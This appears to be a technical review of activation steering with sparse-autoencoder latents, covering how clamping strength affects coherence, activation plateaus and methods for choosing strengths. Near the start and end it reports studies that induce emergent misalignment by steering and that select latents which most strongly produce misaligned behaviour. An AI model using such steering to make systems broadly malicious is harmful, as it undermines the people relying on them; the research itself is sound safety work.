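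Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B at its first 16 layers at once and had a language model score 313 answers for coherence from 0 to 100. Their steering vectors are differences between a fine-tuned model and the original, so the strengths can't be compared with multiples of a latent's maximum activation.

| Strength | Mean coherence | Answers scoring above 50 |
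|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.05 | 313 of 313 |
| 3 | 26.43 | 63 of 313 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 4 of 313 |

One answer at strength 3 began with the same formatting marker four times in a row, and the answer to the same prompt at strength 5 was nearly empty. Cao and colleagues don't claim a phase transition (an abrupt change of state at a critical strength), and five strengths would be too few to establish one. In their main experiments, steering stopped a few tokens into the answer. If this test followed the same schedule, the limit could explain only how the answers begin.

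In the high-strength limit, the model draws each token independently of the earlier ones, so the limit can't explain loops such as "the tower the tower", where the words repeat in order. Phrase loops at moderate strengths probably come from a model's ordinary tendency to continue a pattern already in its context, once steering has made that pattern likely. Louapre got better results with a lower temperature and a small repetition penalty, which fits this explanation.

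### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on a one-layer network with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, and on three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The largest models had 8 billion parameters. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. Each steering vector was the average activation on 500 texts written to express the concept minus the average on 500 texts without it.

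The rise, peak and fall of individual tokens appeared across models and concepts. For each setting, the researchers plotted tokens from among the eight most likely at a strength of 200. Most of these had peaked at a lower strength, and a few rose throughout. Steering towards joy made tokens such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" more likely. In early layers, the tokens that came to dominate were often unrelated to the concept. Gains measured at the last layer identified the tokens that would end up dominating, but gains measured at a middle layer generally did not, as one would expect from a theory that leaves out the layers between the steered layer and the output.

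As predicted, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at high strength in all the models. MMLU accuracy fell as the researchers steered more strongly towards evil.

The evidence for the S-shaped curve was more mixed. At each strength, Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present in 384 sampled texts, 32 for each of 12 prompts. According to the paper's appendix, the prediction was true more often than false. For some concepts and layers, punctuation such as a hyphen or a full stop became the most likely token over a range of strengths, the texts degenerated, and the concept score departed from the curve. The theorem does not rule this out in a real model, where a steering vector can raise the score of a hyphen as easily as that of a relevant word. Early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models,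 and a concept like lying gave a less clean curve than joy.

Another departure came largely from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the concept score rose early, dipped and then rose again. The early texts contained words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. Most of the early rise disappeared with a stricter judge prompt that gave examples of what not to count.

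The judge's original instructions also counted any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text. A curve can therefore stay high at extreme strength even if the text has broken down completely. This helps reconcile the theorem, in which the concept's probability never falls, with the Eiffel Tower sweep, in which the concept score fell once the text had broken down into fragments of the name. The theorem is about the probability of the target tokens, whereas Louapre's judge had to recognise the concept in the text.

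Log-odds can be measured without a judge. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to pairs of prepared answers, one expressing a concept and one expressing its opposite. The log-odds between the two answers grew linearly with strength at first, then curved and levelled off. The combined probability of the pair, which the paper uses to measure whether the model can still do the task, was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions before settling.

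The straight line agrees with the theorems above, and normalization would produce the levelling off, since the scores stop changing. Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation, which assumes that a model's activations on normal input lie close to a limited region of the space and that the later layers handle an activation less reliably the further steering pushes it out of that region. Curves derived from this assumption fit their measurements well, but that doesn't show that distance from the region is the cause. Both explanations can be right, because normalization accounts for the end state and the distance explanation concerns how the decline starts. Neither lets us predict from theory alone the strength at which a particular latent will fail.

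### What carries over to SAE latents

Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave the analysis of SAEs to future work. Their limit result already covers SAE decoder directions, because it holds for any nonzero direction. Their three theorems are harder to apply to SAEs, since a latent doesn't come with the two sets of texts that define M(z).

A natural substitute for the gain is the dot product of the decoder direction and the token's row of W, which Neuronpedia uses to list the tokens a latent favours. With this substitute, the formula for the steered probabilities still holds in the simplified model, as does the result that most tokens' probabilities rise, peak and fall. The S-shaped rise in the probability of the whole concept and the order of the peaks also require that the concept's tokens have positive gains and no other tokens do. According to the paper's appendix, the main theorems hold wherever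 this separation does. The separation follows from the assumptions for a difference of means, but has to be checked for an SAE latent.

Even when the list of favoured tokens looks right, the later layers can change the outcome. For example, the "primary" latent that Arad and colleagues steered in layer 8 most favours forms of that word, so the simplified theory predicts that strong steering would make the model repeat "primary". The model repeated "school" instead. Similarly, Louapre's model repeated the token "E", which the Eiffel Tower latent doesn't directly favour. In both cases, the later layers apparently processed the added direction as information about the text so far and predicted what should come next. This would fit the intermediate stage, since both latents act well before the output and the layers after them still shape the text. As the strength grows without bound, the favoured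 tokens should take over, apart from the effect of the learned constants in the last normalization. Clamping such a latent at steadily increasing strengths and recording the most likely next token at each one would show whether, and at what strength, the model switches from "school" to "primary".

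## What strong clamping does to the model's internal activations

The theory of next-token probabilities explains little about the layers between the clamp and the output. Training fitted those layers to the activations that ordinary text produces. Researchers often say breakdown occurs because strong steering creates an off-distribution activation, meaning an internal state unlike any that ordinary text produces. The term covers three conditions, and a clamp can meet one without the others.

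### Three ways to be off-distribution

Clamping a latent at five times its maximum holds it at a value it never reached in the text used to measure that maximum. This happens only when the clamp is above 1× the maximum.

The second condition concerns context. The Eiffel Tower latent is naturally inactive on nearly all text, but a clamp keeps it active on every token, including those in a question about starting a business. In real text about the tower, latents for Paris, landmarks and travel are probably active too. In the business question they are mostly inactive, so the clamp creates a combination of active latents that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. Setting the clamp to half or a tenth of the maximum has the same problem.

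The third condition is about the whole activation vector, which may become unusually long or point in an unusual direction. If the decoder direction is perpendicular to the activation, a clamp of relative strength s turns the vector by arctan(s) and multiplies its length by √(1 + s²). The table applies these formulas to the Eiffel Tower latent in Louapre's sweep.

| Clamped value | Multiple of the maximum | Relative strength | Rotation | Length compared with normal |
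|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 9° | 1.01 |
| 4.77 | 1 | 0.32 | 18° | 1.05 |
| 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 30° | 1.15 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 47.7 | 10 | 3.2 | 73° | 3.33 |

Clamping rotates the activation vector somewhat at every strength, even below the latent's maximum, so this condition is a matter of degree. For this latent, the vector hardly lengthens until the clamp is well above the maximum. Clamping a latent with a larger maximum relative to the vector's length would distort the vector more at the same multiple of the maximum.

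Lengthening the residual stream has an effect even though each layer normalizes its input, because later layers still add outputs of roughly their usual size. If the residual stream is 3.3 times as long, the same output changes its direction by only about a third as much. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares the effects of changing direction and changing length in Pythia, a family of small open models. Small rotations raised the loss on ordinary text by up to 42.9 times as much as changes in length did, but changes in length did more damage to subject-verb agreement. Other model families behaved differently, so the comparison may not apply to Llama or Gemma.

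### How far an activation can move before later layers respond

Measurements suggest that models tolerate small departures from natural activations, so clamping a latent below its maximum need not damage the text. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length fixed. They measured the change in next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It barely rose until the rotation reached about 40°.

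The flat stretch, called an activation plateau, appeared only around activations the model produced itself. When the researchers started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed at once. They suggest that the plateau comes from error correction. The many directions a model packs into one vector interfere with one another, and later layers would need to suppress the resulting small stray values. Heimersheim adds that the explanation may be simpler, for instance that GPT-2 behaves oddly off-distribution.

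Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two natural activations instead. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". At the last position, they replaced the activation after the first layer with a mixture

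A + α(B − A)

where A and B are the two prompts' activations and α goes from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. They measured how far the activation after the last layer moved from its original position. For dissimilar prompts, the distance stayed nearly flat, jumped at some intermediate α and then flattened again. For similar prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it rose in nearly a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts share a stable region, within which the output hardly changes, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions.

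They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Because they measured the distance before the softmax, the flat stretches are separate from the threshold that softmax creates. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, the family used in most of the SAE sweeps described above.

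Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced where the flat stretches, or plateaus, come from in GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them, so interpolating early in the model produced the clearest steps. They froze parts of each layer by fixing each part's output at its average over all the interpolation steps. Freezing the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, made little difference. Freezing the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, removed the plateaus entirely. A version of the model without its normalization steps gave almost identical curves, so the plateaus do not require normalization.

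Clamping a latent in a late layer should affect the output more gradually at first than clamping it in an early layer, because the change passes through fewer MLP blocks. Janiak and colleagues found a smoother jump when they interpolated after layer 7 of Qwen2 1.5B than after layer 1.

### Whether SAE directions get through sooner

If a latent's decoder direction matches something the model uses, a push along it should overcome the model's error correction at a shorter length than a random push would. Testing this requires a fair random comparison, which *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed was missing from an earlier test by Heimersheim and Mendel. The directions in that test pointed from the original activation towards another vector, so each also subtracted part of the original activation, which alone changes the output a lot. Heimersheim has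 since said he is less confident in the earlier finding that the model is more sensitive to some directions than others.

Lee and Heimersheim built a better baseline from the difference between two artificial activations with realistic covariance. They added vectors of length 0 to 101 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, at every token position, over about 2 million tokens. Two real activations at that layer are 81.59 apart on average. The SAE directions belonged to latents that were inactive in the text, so the test reproduces the second condition above, a latent active out of context.

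Every SAE direction tested changed the output more than a direction drawn uniformly at random. Compared with the realistic baseline, the result depended on the SAE. Directions from sparser SAEs, which use fewer active latents per token, had larger effects. Two vectors of the same length can therefore have a strong effect with one SAE and a weak effect with another, even in the same layer of the same model.

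The same baseline changed the interpretation of an earlier, puzzling result. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction had altered the model's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction, which suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful. With the realistic baseline, the gap mostly closed, though this varied by layer. Anthropic's clamp avoids this damage because it keeps the error term. But the correction still matters for judging any steered activation, because almost any structured change looks exceptional when compared with uniformly random noise.

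*Finding features in transformers* (2026), a later research update, compares the effects of pushing activations along different directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. Small rotations along difference-of-means vectors, such as English to Mandarin, produced a response in the late layers. Most SAE directions needed much larger rotations and behaved like random directions, whether the latents were strongly active on the prompt or picked at random.

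Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a finer test on Gemma 2 9B. They rotated activations at layer 2 towards mixtures of two directions and recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer's response crossed a set threshold. They model the response as depending on

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the push along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are how sensitive the model is to each. If p is 2, only a push's overall size matters and no direction is special. If p is above 2, the model responds more to a push along one direction than to the same push split between two. They found p of about 2.3 for difference-of-means directions in six models, a smaller value still above 2 for SAE directions, and about 2 for random ones.

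The preference is small. With p = 2.3 and two equally effective directions, a push split evenly between them has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p), or about 1.05, times as long as a push along one of them to break the plateau. The advantage is even smaller for SAE directions, which have a lower p. The researchers also tested only the 33 latents that were most active on a sample of web text, which may differ from a rare one like the Eiffel Tower's. The clear steps in Gemma 2 9B qualify the exception that Janiak and colleagues reported, though the two groups used different tests and possibly different Gemma models.

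### Familiar values in unfamiliar combinations

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of context by building artificial activations out of SAE latents. They took a real activation and replaced each active latent with another of similar rarity, keeping the original activation values. This produced an arbitrary combination of latents with ordinary values. A more careful version also kept the original angles between the most active latent's direction and the directions of the other latents.

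Giglemiani and colleagues then pushed real and artificial activations at layer 1 towards random ones, and recorded the strength at which the final layer's response crossed a fixed level. Real activations had the widest plateaus, artificial activations with arbitrary combinations had the narrowest, and the carefully built artificial ones fell in between. They found that SAE reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference.

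So an activation can lose some of its resistance to disturbance without any latent exceeding its usual range. The loss should be smaller for a single clamp, because a clamp changes one latent while the experiment replaces every active latent. None of these studies measured the plateau around a clamped activation. Measuring it at several strengths below the maximum would show how much the second condition matters on its own.

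### Comparing the internal threshold with the visible one

The flat stretch followed by a jump looks like the first part of a strength sweep, and relative strength allows a rough comparison between the two. For rotations, the table gives relative strength as the tangent of the angle, as for a perpendicular push. For the results from Giglemiani and colleagues, it divides the push lengths by their typical activation length of 56.

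| Source and model | Direction of the push | What happens | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Mendel, GPT-2 small | Random | Output starts to change, at about 40° | 0.84 |
| Giglemiani and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Towards a random activation | Late-layer response rises fastest | 0.47 |
| Giglemiani and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Towards a real activation | Late-layer response rises fastest | 0.37 |
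| *Finding features in transformers*, Qwen 3 1.7B | English to Mandarin | Share of Mandarin output peaks, at about 20° | 0.36 |
| Louapre, Llama 3.1 8B | Eiffel Tower latent | Concept starts to appear | 0.33 |
| Louapre, Llama 3.1 8B | Eiffel Tower latent | Fluency drops | 0.47 to 0.6 |

These values all lie between a third and a little under one, an encouraging but rough agreement. The GPT-2 experiments changed the activation of a single token in an early layer and measured the effect immediately. Louapre changed every token's activation in a middle layer while the model wrote long answers, so the effect could build up. Directions also differ greatly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive directions produced up to about 70 times the KL divergence of the least responsive.

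Only one of these sources compared the internal response and the output at the same strengths. Replying to a question under *Finding features in transformers*, one of the researchers described tests in Qwen 3 1.7B in which the output began to change at about the rotation where the late-layer response became nonzero. At 20°, close to where the internal response peaked, about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin. The reply included no plot, the tests used a difference-of-means vector, and the researcher noted that the effect varies with the input and the concept. Testing this for an SAE latent would require recording the late-layer response and the judge's marks over the same sweep of strengths.

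Even a close match would explain only where the effect begins. Janiak and colleagues found a second flat stretch because their path ended at another natural activation. A clamp's path runs in a straight line along the decoder direction and usually has no such end point, so it may never reach another region where the later layers work normally.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes natural activations as lying in basins, regions towards which successive layers pull nearby activations. It proposes that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, and examines this for refusal and for switching languages. If the same holds for SAE latents, the usable clamping strengths would be those that put the activation inside a basin for the concept, and the output would break down at strengths that push it out. A latent with no usable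 range, such as the "primary" latent in the sweep by Arad and colleagues, would be one that does not move the activation into a suitable basin at any strength. This extension is speculative, because the paper steers towards behaviours that the model already shows on ordinary prompts, and mentioning a rare concept in an unrelated answer is not like those behaviours.

### Moving steered activations back towards natural ones

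A stronger test of the off-distribution explanation is to move the activation back toward its usual distribution after steering. If the text becomes more fluent while the concept stays equally strong, the off-distribution activation caused at least part of the loss of fluency.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) runs this test with SAE steering in the base version of Llama 8B. It introduces GLP, a diffusion model (the kind of network many image generators use) that learns to produce realistic language model activations. After steering, GLP edits the activation to make it more natural while trying to preserve its meaning. A judging model scores concept and fluency from 0 to 2 at a range of steering strengths.

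GLP improved the curve of concept against fluency, so the text was more fluent at a given concept score. The comparison has to cover the whole range of strengths because an edit could raise fluency by undoing some of the steering, which would only move the scores back along the same curve, as if the researchers had chosen a weaker setting. The improvement supports the view that part of the breakdown comes from the unnatural state of the activations and not from the presence of the concept. GLP had large distortions to correct, since the steering vector often had to be at least as long as the activation, and a perpendicular push of that length rotates the activation by 45° or more.

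The improvement doesn't show which kind of unnaturalness GLP repaired. GLP could have shortened the vector, lowered the latent's excessive value, or added latents that normally accompany the concept. Comparing GLP with simpler corrections that each make only one of these changes would help distinguish these possibilities.

Restoring the vector's original length is the simplest correction. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines it with a repetition penalty and reports more fluent text than with neither. The paper attributes the gain to keeping activations close to their natural range. But a repetition penalty can reduce repetition by itself, so changing both at once can't show what restoring the length contributes.

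Limiting which tokens are steered and how far they move can also help. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, which uses steering vectors from classifiers rather than SAEs, compares uniform addition with a rule based on each token's position along the steering direction. The rule leaves a token alone if it already lies on the desired side of a boundary, and otherwise moves it to a target value. The target is the average position of examples that show the desired trait, plus a chosen multiple of their standard deviation, so a modest multiple stays within the natural range. In conversations of five or ten turns with Llama 3.3 70B, uniform addition led to heavy repetition within and between turns, while the selective rule led to much less and kept the trait. The improvement could come from the natural target or from steering fewer tokens, since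 the rule changes both.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) builds a possible correction into the model. Some layers convert the activation into a sparse code and keep only the strongest entries, which can remove small stray components from steering before they spread. In the paper's steering test, this model reached a peak concept score of about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary dense model, and its fluency fell more slowly as steering strength rose. However, the two models were trained separately and have different steering directions, so better directions could explain the advantage without any correction.

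All of these methods push along a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight paths with curved ones that follow the region natural activations occupy. For the days of the week, the curved path shifted the model's predictions from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. A straight path cut through the interior of the curve, and the predictions jumped between days that aren't neighbours. These jumps did not require an extreme push, because the straight path starts and ends at natural activations. Most single latents have no such ordered series of natural states, so a curved path for them would have to be found another way.

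A related possibility in Xu and colleagues' model is that a straight path leaves the neighbourhood of the manifold and comes near it again at another strength. Text quality would then not have to fall steadily as the clamp gets stronger. The sweeps described above mostly show a steady fall, though a brief recovery would be easy to miss with a coarse grid of strengths.

### The weak activations that strong clamping leaves out

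A latent's behaviour far above its maximum may also be a poor guide to what it does in ordinary use. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a post about the Claude experiments, argues this about the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The post accepts that very high activations correspond to the bridge, but text that activates the latent at a typical strength is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own automated ratings. The author estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that fewer than 10% of the latent's activations are high enough to fit the "Golden Gate Bridge" label. Clamping at ten times the maximum tests the label in a range that natural text never reaches, and the post points out that Anthropic didn't show a clamp at a tenth of the maximum.

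The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", since the association holds only in extreme cases. Steering a model with a latent requires only that the strong clamp work, but shutting a model down whenever a "code error" latent activates will cause many false alarms unless weak activations also mean code errors. Raising the activation threshold for a shutdown would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

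One commenter in the thread agrees that the strongest examples shouldn't define a latent, but argues that counting activations gives too much weight to the weak ones. Removing small activations harms the model's predictions, but less than removing large ones does. The commenter proposes weighting each activation by its size. For example, if 10% of a latent's active tokens concern the bridge, with an average activation of 8, and the other 90% don't, with an average of 0.5, the bridge accounts for 64% of the total activation (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.45)).

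The same commenter suggests that weak activations may have a separate use. A latent could combine the bridge and positive sentiment, for example, and someone who knows only its strong activations would understand it only when the bridge part is large. Switching off a "code error" latent might then damage unrelated abilities that rely on its weak values. As evidence against this, the commenter cites Anthropic's test, in which researchers switched off the code-error latent on code with an error and the model predicted the output of error-free code. The post's author replies that this is the kind of limitation that concerns them, and suggests ignoring activations below about half the maximum when interpreting a latent.

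Activation plateaus could favour the size-weighted view, because if later layers suppress small changes, many weak activations may have little effect on the output by themselves. But the plateau measurements changed only one direction at a time, and a natural activation contains many weak latents that could act together. The Eiffel Tower sweep doesn't settle the question either, because it added the latent to unrelated text, where a weak activation may have a different effect than it does where the model produces it. A more direct experiment would be to remove only a latent's weak activations on natural text and measure how the model's predictions change there. This would keep the latent at values it normally takes.

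## Why published strengths disagree and how to choose one

Anthropic's examples clamp latents in Claude 3 Sonnet at 5 to 10 times their maximum activation, and the model still writes readable text about the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Eiffel Tower latent worked best at about twice its maximum, and coefficients above 20, about 4 times the maximum, almost always produced gibberish. These strengths are multiples of each latent's maximum, so they don't account for the length of the activation vector that the clamp changes.

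### Converting multiples to relative strength

The Eiffel Tower latent has a maximum of 4.77, which is 32% of the typical activation length in its layer (about 15). The table compares it with two hypothetical latents whose maxima are smaller shares of the typical length.

| Multiple of the maximum | Eiffel Tower latent (32%) | Imaginary latent (13%) | Imaginary latent (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
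| 2× | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 5× | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 10× | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

At 10 times its maximum, the latent with the 5% maximum reaches a relative strength of 0.5, slightly below the Eiffel Tower latent's best setting of 0.57. If both models fail at similar relative strengths, the same multiple could ruin the text with one latent and work well with another.

Checking this explanation for the Golden Gate Bridge latent requires its maximum and the typical activation length in the same units. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the activations before training so that the typical length is about √D, where D is the number of entries in the activation vector. Anthropic hasn't published D because it keeps the model's size secret, and it also left the units off some plots. The explanation is therefore possible, but no one outside the company can confirm it.

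Llama's answers collapsed above a relative strength of about 0.67. To stay below that level, as the explanation requires, a latent clamped at 5× its maximum needs a maximum of at most 13% of the typical length, and one clamped at 10× needs at most 6.7%.

A rough estimate suggests that 13% is a more plausible maximum for the bridge latent than 5%. In Anthropic's SAEs, fewer than 300 latents per token accounted for at least 65% of the variance. If 300 perpendicular latents of equal size accounted for that 65%, each would contribute √(0.65 ÷ 300), or 4.7%, of the vector's typical distance from its average. A latent's maximum should be well above an average share, so 5% looks low for a latent as specific as the bridge's. The estimate is crude because real contributions are very unequal, and each latent's share of the vector's full length is smaller if the average activation is long.

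The training penalty also lowers the recorded maxima. Suppose only one latent is active and the vector's true component along that latent's direction is a. Training then minimizes (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, so the recorded value is 2.5 less than the true component. With D = 4,096, the typical vector length would be 64, and a latent with a recorded maximum of 3.2 (5% of that length) would have a true component of 5.7. Clamping it to ten times the recorded maximum gives 32, which is 5.6 times the true component. For a latent with a recorded maximum of 20, the correction is only about a tenth. An SAE trained with a different penalty would need a different correction, so the same multiple may mean different things for two SAEs trained on the same model.

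### Other explanations for the gap

The two published figures also represent different things. An average score over 50 prompts peaked at twice the maximum, whereas Anthropic used 5 to 10 times the maximum for examples. In Anthropic's later test of 29 latents, exam accuracy dropped sharply beyond a steering factor of 5, so much of the range from 5 to 10 probably damaged Claude too, even where the printed answers read well.

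Choosing good examples makes higher strengths appear to work. In Llama, a coefficient of 11 (2.3×) gave a clear mention of the Eiffel Tower on the business prompt, although the average score had already collapsed. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because almost every answer at coefficients above 20 was gibberish, so there were hardly any good ones to choose.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic also picked their four introductory latents, including the bridge latent, because they were straightforward to interpret, and they warn that these four don't represent the whole dictionary. Latents in the same layer can work best at very different strengths. Arad and colleagues found that the best strengths for two latents in one layer of Gemma 2 differed by a factor of 2.5, the same ratio as between 2× and 5×. Both strengths use the same unit, so the added vectors also differ in length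 by that factor.

The dictionaries differ even more. The bridge latent comes from an SAE with about 34 million latents, 256 times as many as the Llama SAE. About 65% of them never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. A larger dictionary could give the bridge a cleaner direction, which might allow a stronger clamp. It could also split the concept among several latents with smaller maxima, so clamping one of them would take a higher multiple of its maximum for the same push. Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the same layer, so it could test this by sweeping the clamp strength for one concept in each.

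Model size has the least direct evidence of these explanations. Auto Steer caused a smaller loss in the 70B Llama model, but this may be because the setting was weaker rather than because the model is more robust. No sweep so far has compared closely matched latents in a small and a large model.

Researchers could test the conversion directly on an open model by choosing latents from one layer, with maxima ranging from 5% to 40% of the typical length, and sweeping the strength of each. If relative strength is the better unit, the breakdown points should vary less in that unit than in multiples of the maximum. The two Gemma latents suggest that some variation would remain in either unit.

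### Whether relative strength carries over

Studies that report relative strength give a partial check, although most of them steer with other kinds of vector. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) found that all six models tested represent internally whether someone sharing a finished project wants it acknowledged or criticised, but that three of them often offer feedback even when the person wants only acknowledgement. Kwon steered the models to act on the intent they already represented, using a direction taken from the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two cases apart and multiplying the coefficient by the layer's mean activation length.

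When people wanted acknowledgement, Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, left out unwanted feedback in 65% of its replies at baseline. That share rose to 82% at a relative strength of 0.5 and 98% at 1.0. Kwon excluded 1.5, where the text lost coherence. With 60 messages, the 95% interval at 0.5 (72% to 92%) overlaps the baseline interval (53% to 77%), but the interval at 1.0 does not.

| Study | Direction and model | Strength that worked | Upper end |
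|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower sweep | SAE latent, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | Collapse above 0.67 |
| Persona features | SAE latents, OpenAI model | 0.4 for most latents | Grid ends at 0.75 |
| Kwon | Classifier direction, Qwen2.5 3B | 1.0 | Incoherent at 1.5 |
| Kwon | Classifier direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | Not reported |

The second row comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studies models that become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers measured strength as a multiple of the typical scale of activations at the SAE's layer. If that scale is the activation length, their usual strength of 0.4 would be 1.3 times the Eiffel Tower latent's maximum, but 8 times the maximum of a latent that peaks at 5% of the typical length.

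The strengths that worked span a factor of 2.5, from 0.4 to 1.0, while the multiples in the original dispute span a factor of more than 5. This favours relative strength, but part of the agreement comes from which strengths the researchers chose to try. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, for example, sweeps from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so it could not have found a best strength of 3.

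Kwon's setup also made it easier for text to pass as coherent than the Eiffel Tower sweep did. Kwon added the vector only at the latest token position, limited replies to about 40 tokens, and judged coherence by length and the share of distinct tokens, which would miss fluent nonsense. Even where the text stayed coherent, steering made the two Qwen models that Kwon tested less likely to give feedback when people explicitly asked for blunt criticism. The rates fell from 77% and 80% to 7% and 12%.

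Dividing strengths by activation length doesn't make layers equivalent either. In Qwen2.5 3B, steering at layer 24 left the share of suitable replies at 67%, almost the unsteered level. The share reached 100% at layer 28 and 88% at layer 33. Across Kwon's six models, the best layer ranged from 57% to 85% of the way through the network.

The typical length depends on which tokens the average includes. The first few tokens of a text often have unusually long activations, so *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) leaves out the first three. If one token in a hundred were 20 times as long as the rest, the square root of the average squared length would be about 2.2 times the ordinary length, and every relative strength based on it would be less than half as large. Scaling the push by each token's own length avoids the average, but it would push that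 one token 20 times as far as the others.

### Grid search on a combined score

Relative strength can narrow the range to search, but a researcher still has to find the best setting for each latent. The most direct method is a grid search:

1. Choose a layer and a latent, and list the strengths to try.
2. Generate answers to the same prompts at every strength.
3. Have a judge mark each answer for the concept, fluency and instruction following.
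4. Combine the marks, for example by their harmonic mean, and pick the strength with the highest average.
5. Score that strength again on new prompts.

The last step matters because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to chance. Testing 15 strengths on 50 prompts takes 750 answers, and 2,250 calls to the judge if each answer's three marks are judged separately. Testing every strength at each of 32 layers would take 24,000 answers.

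A coarse grid of strengths can miss a narrow usable range. If the Eiffel Tower sweep had moved in steps of the latent's maximum activation, it would have tested 4.77, which has no visible effect, and then 9.54, which is close to the collapse. The result also depends on how the marks are combined into one score, since a plain average would have ranked no steering highest.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) treats the choice of layer and strength as a search with a fixed number of trials. A method that used earlier results to choose the next trial found good settings more reliably than an evenly spaced grid with the same number of trials. It still used a substantial part of its trials on layers with little chance of success, so the researchers use the geometry of the activations to rule out layers before the search begins. For some concepts this saves few trials, because even a coarse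 search quickly finds a good setting.

### The strongest setting that stays coherent

A second approach ignores the concept while choosing the strength and looks for the point at which the text starts to break. The *Narrow Finetuning* study does this for vectors that capture the difference between a model before and after specialised training:

1. Scale the vector to the average activation length, so that a factor of 1 means a relative strength of 1.
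2. Start with the range from 0 to 100 and test the midpoint by generating ten texts at temperature 1.2.
3. Ask a small judging model whether each text is coherent. If at least eight pass, continue in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half.
4. Stop after ten rounds.
5. Repeat with two more prompts, using five rounds each and a range from 0 to twice the first result, and average the three factors.

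The whole search takes 200 short texts and 200 judgements, a small fraction of what the grid above needs. But its starting range wastes the first six rounds, whose midpoints run from 50 down to 1.6, all above the strength at which Kwon's text broke. After ten rounds the remaining interval is about 0.1 wide, which is coarse for the Eiffel Tower latent, whose whole transition runs from 0.33 to 0.67.

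Halving the range also works only if every test gives the right result. At a strength where 30% of texts are incoherent, ten samples still pass the 8-out-of-10 rule 38% of the time, and after one wrong result the search never returns to the half it discarded. The final average can also be too strong for some prompts. If three prompts have limits of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average of 0.6 exceeds the first prompt's limit.

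The search doesn't measure whether the concept is present. This is reasonable when the vector already represents something the researchers want to amplify, but the search would also assign a "best" strength to a latent with no usable range.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a similar search to compare steering methods. It looks for the coefficient at which average coherence meets a chosen target, then estimates how strongly the text shows the desired trait at that level. Suppose a method has a trait score of 60 at a coherence of 82 and a trait score of 70 at a coherence of 74. A straight line between the two points gives a trait score of 62.5 at a target coherence of 80. Comparing clamping with addition in the same way would prevent either from looking better only because it ran at a gentler strength.

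In OpenAI's persona-features study, researchers first steered with each of 1,000 latents at a strength of 0.4 and kept the 40 that most strongly produced misalignment. For each of these, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and reported misalignment at the highest one where the model's incoherence score was 10% or less. To suppress misalignment, they did the same with negative strengths.

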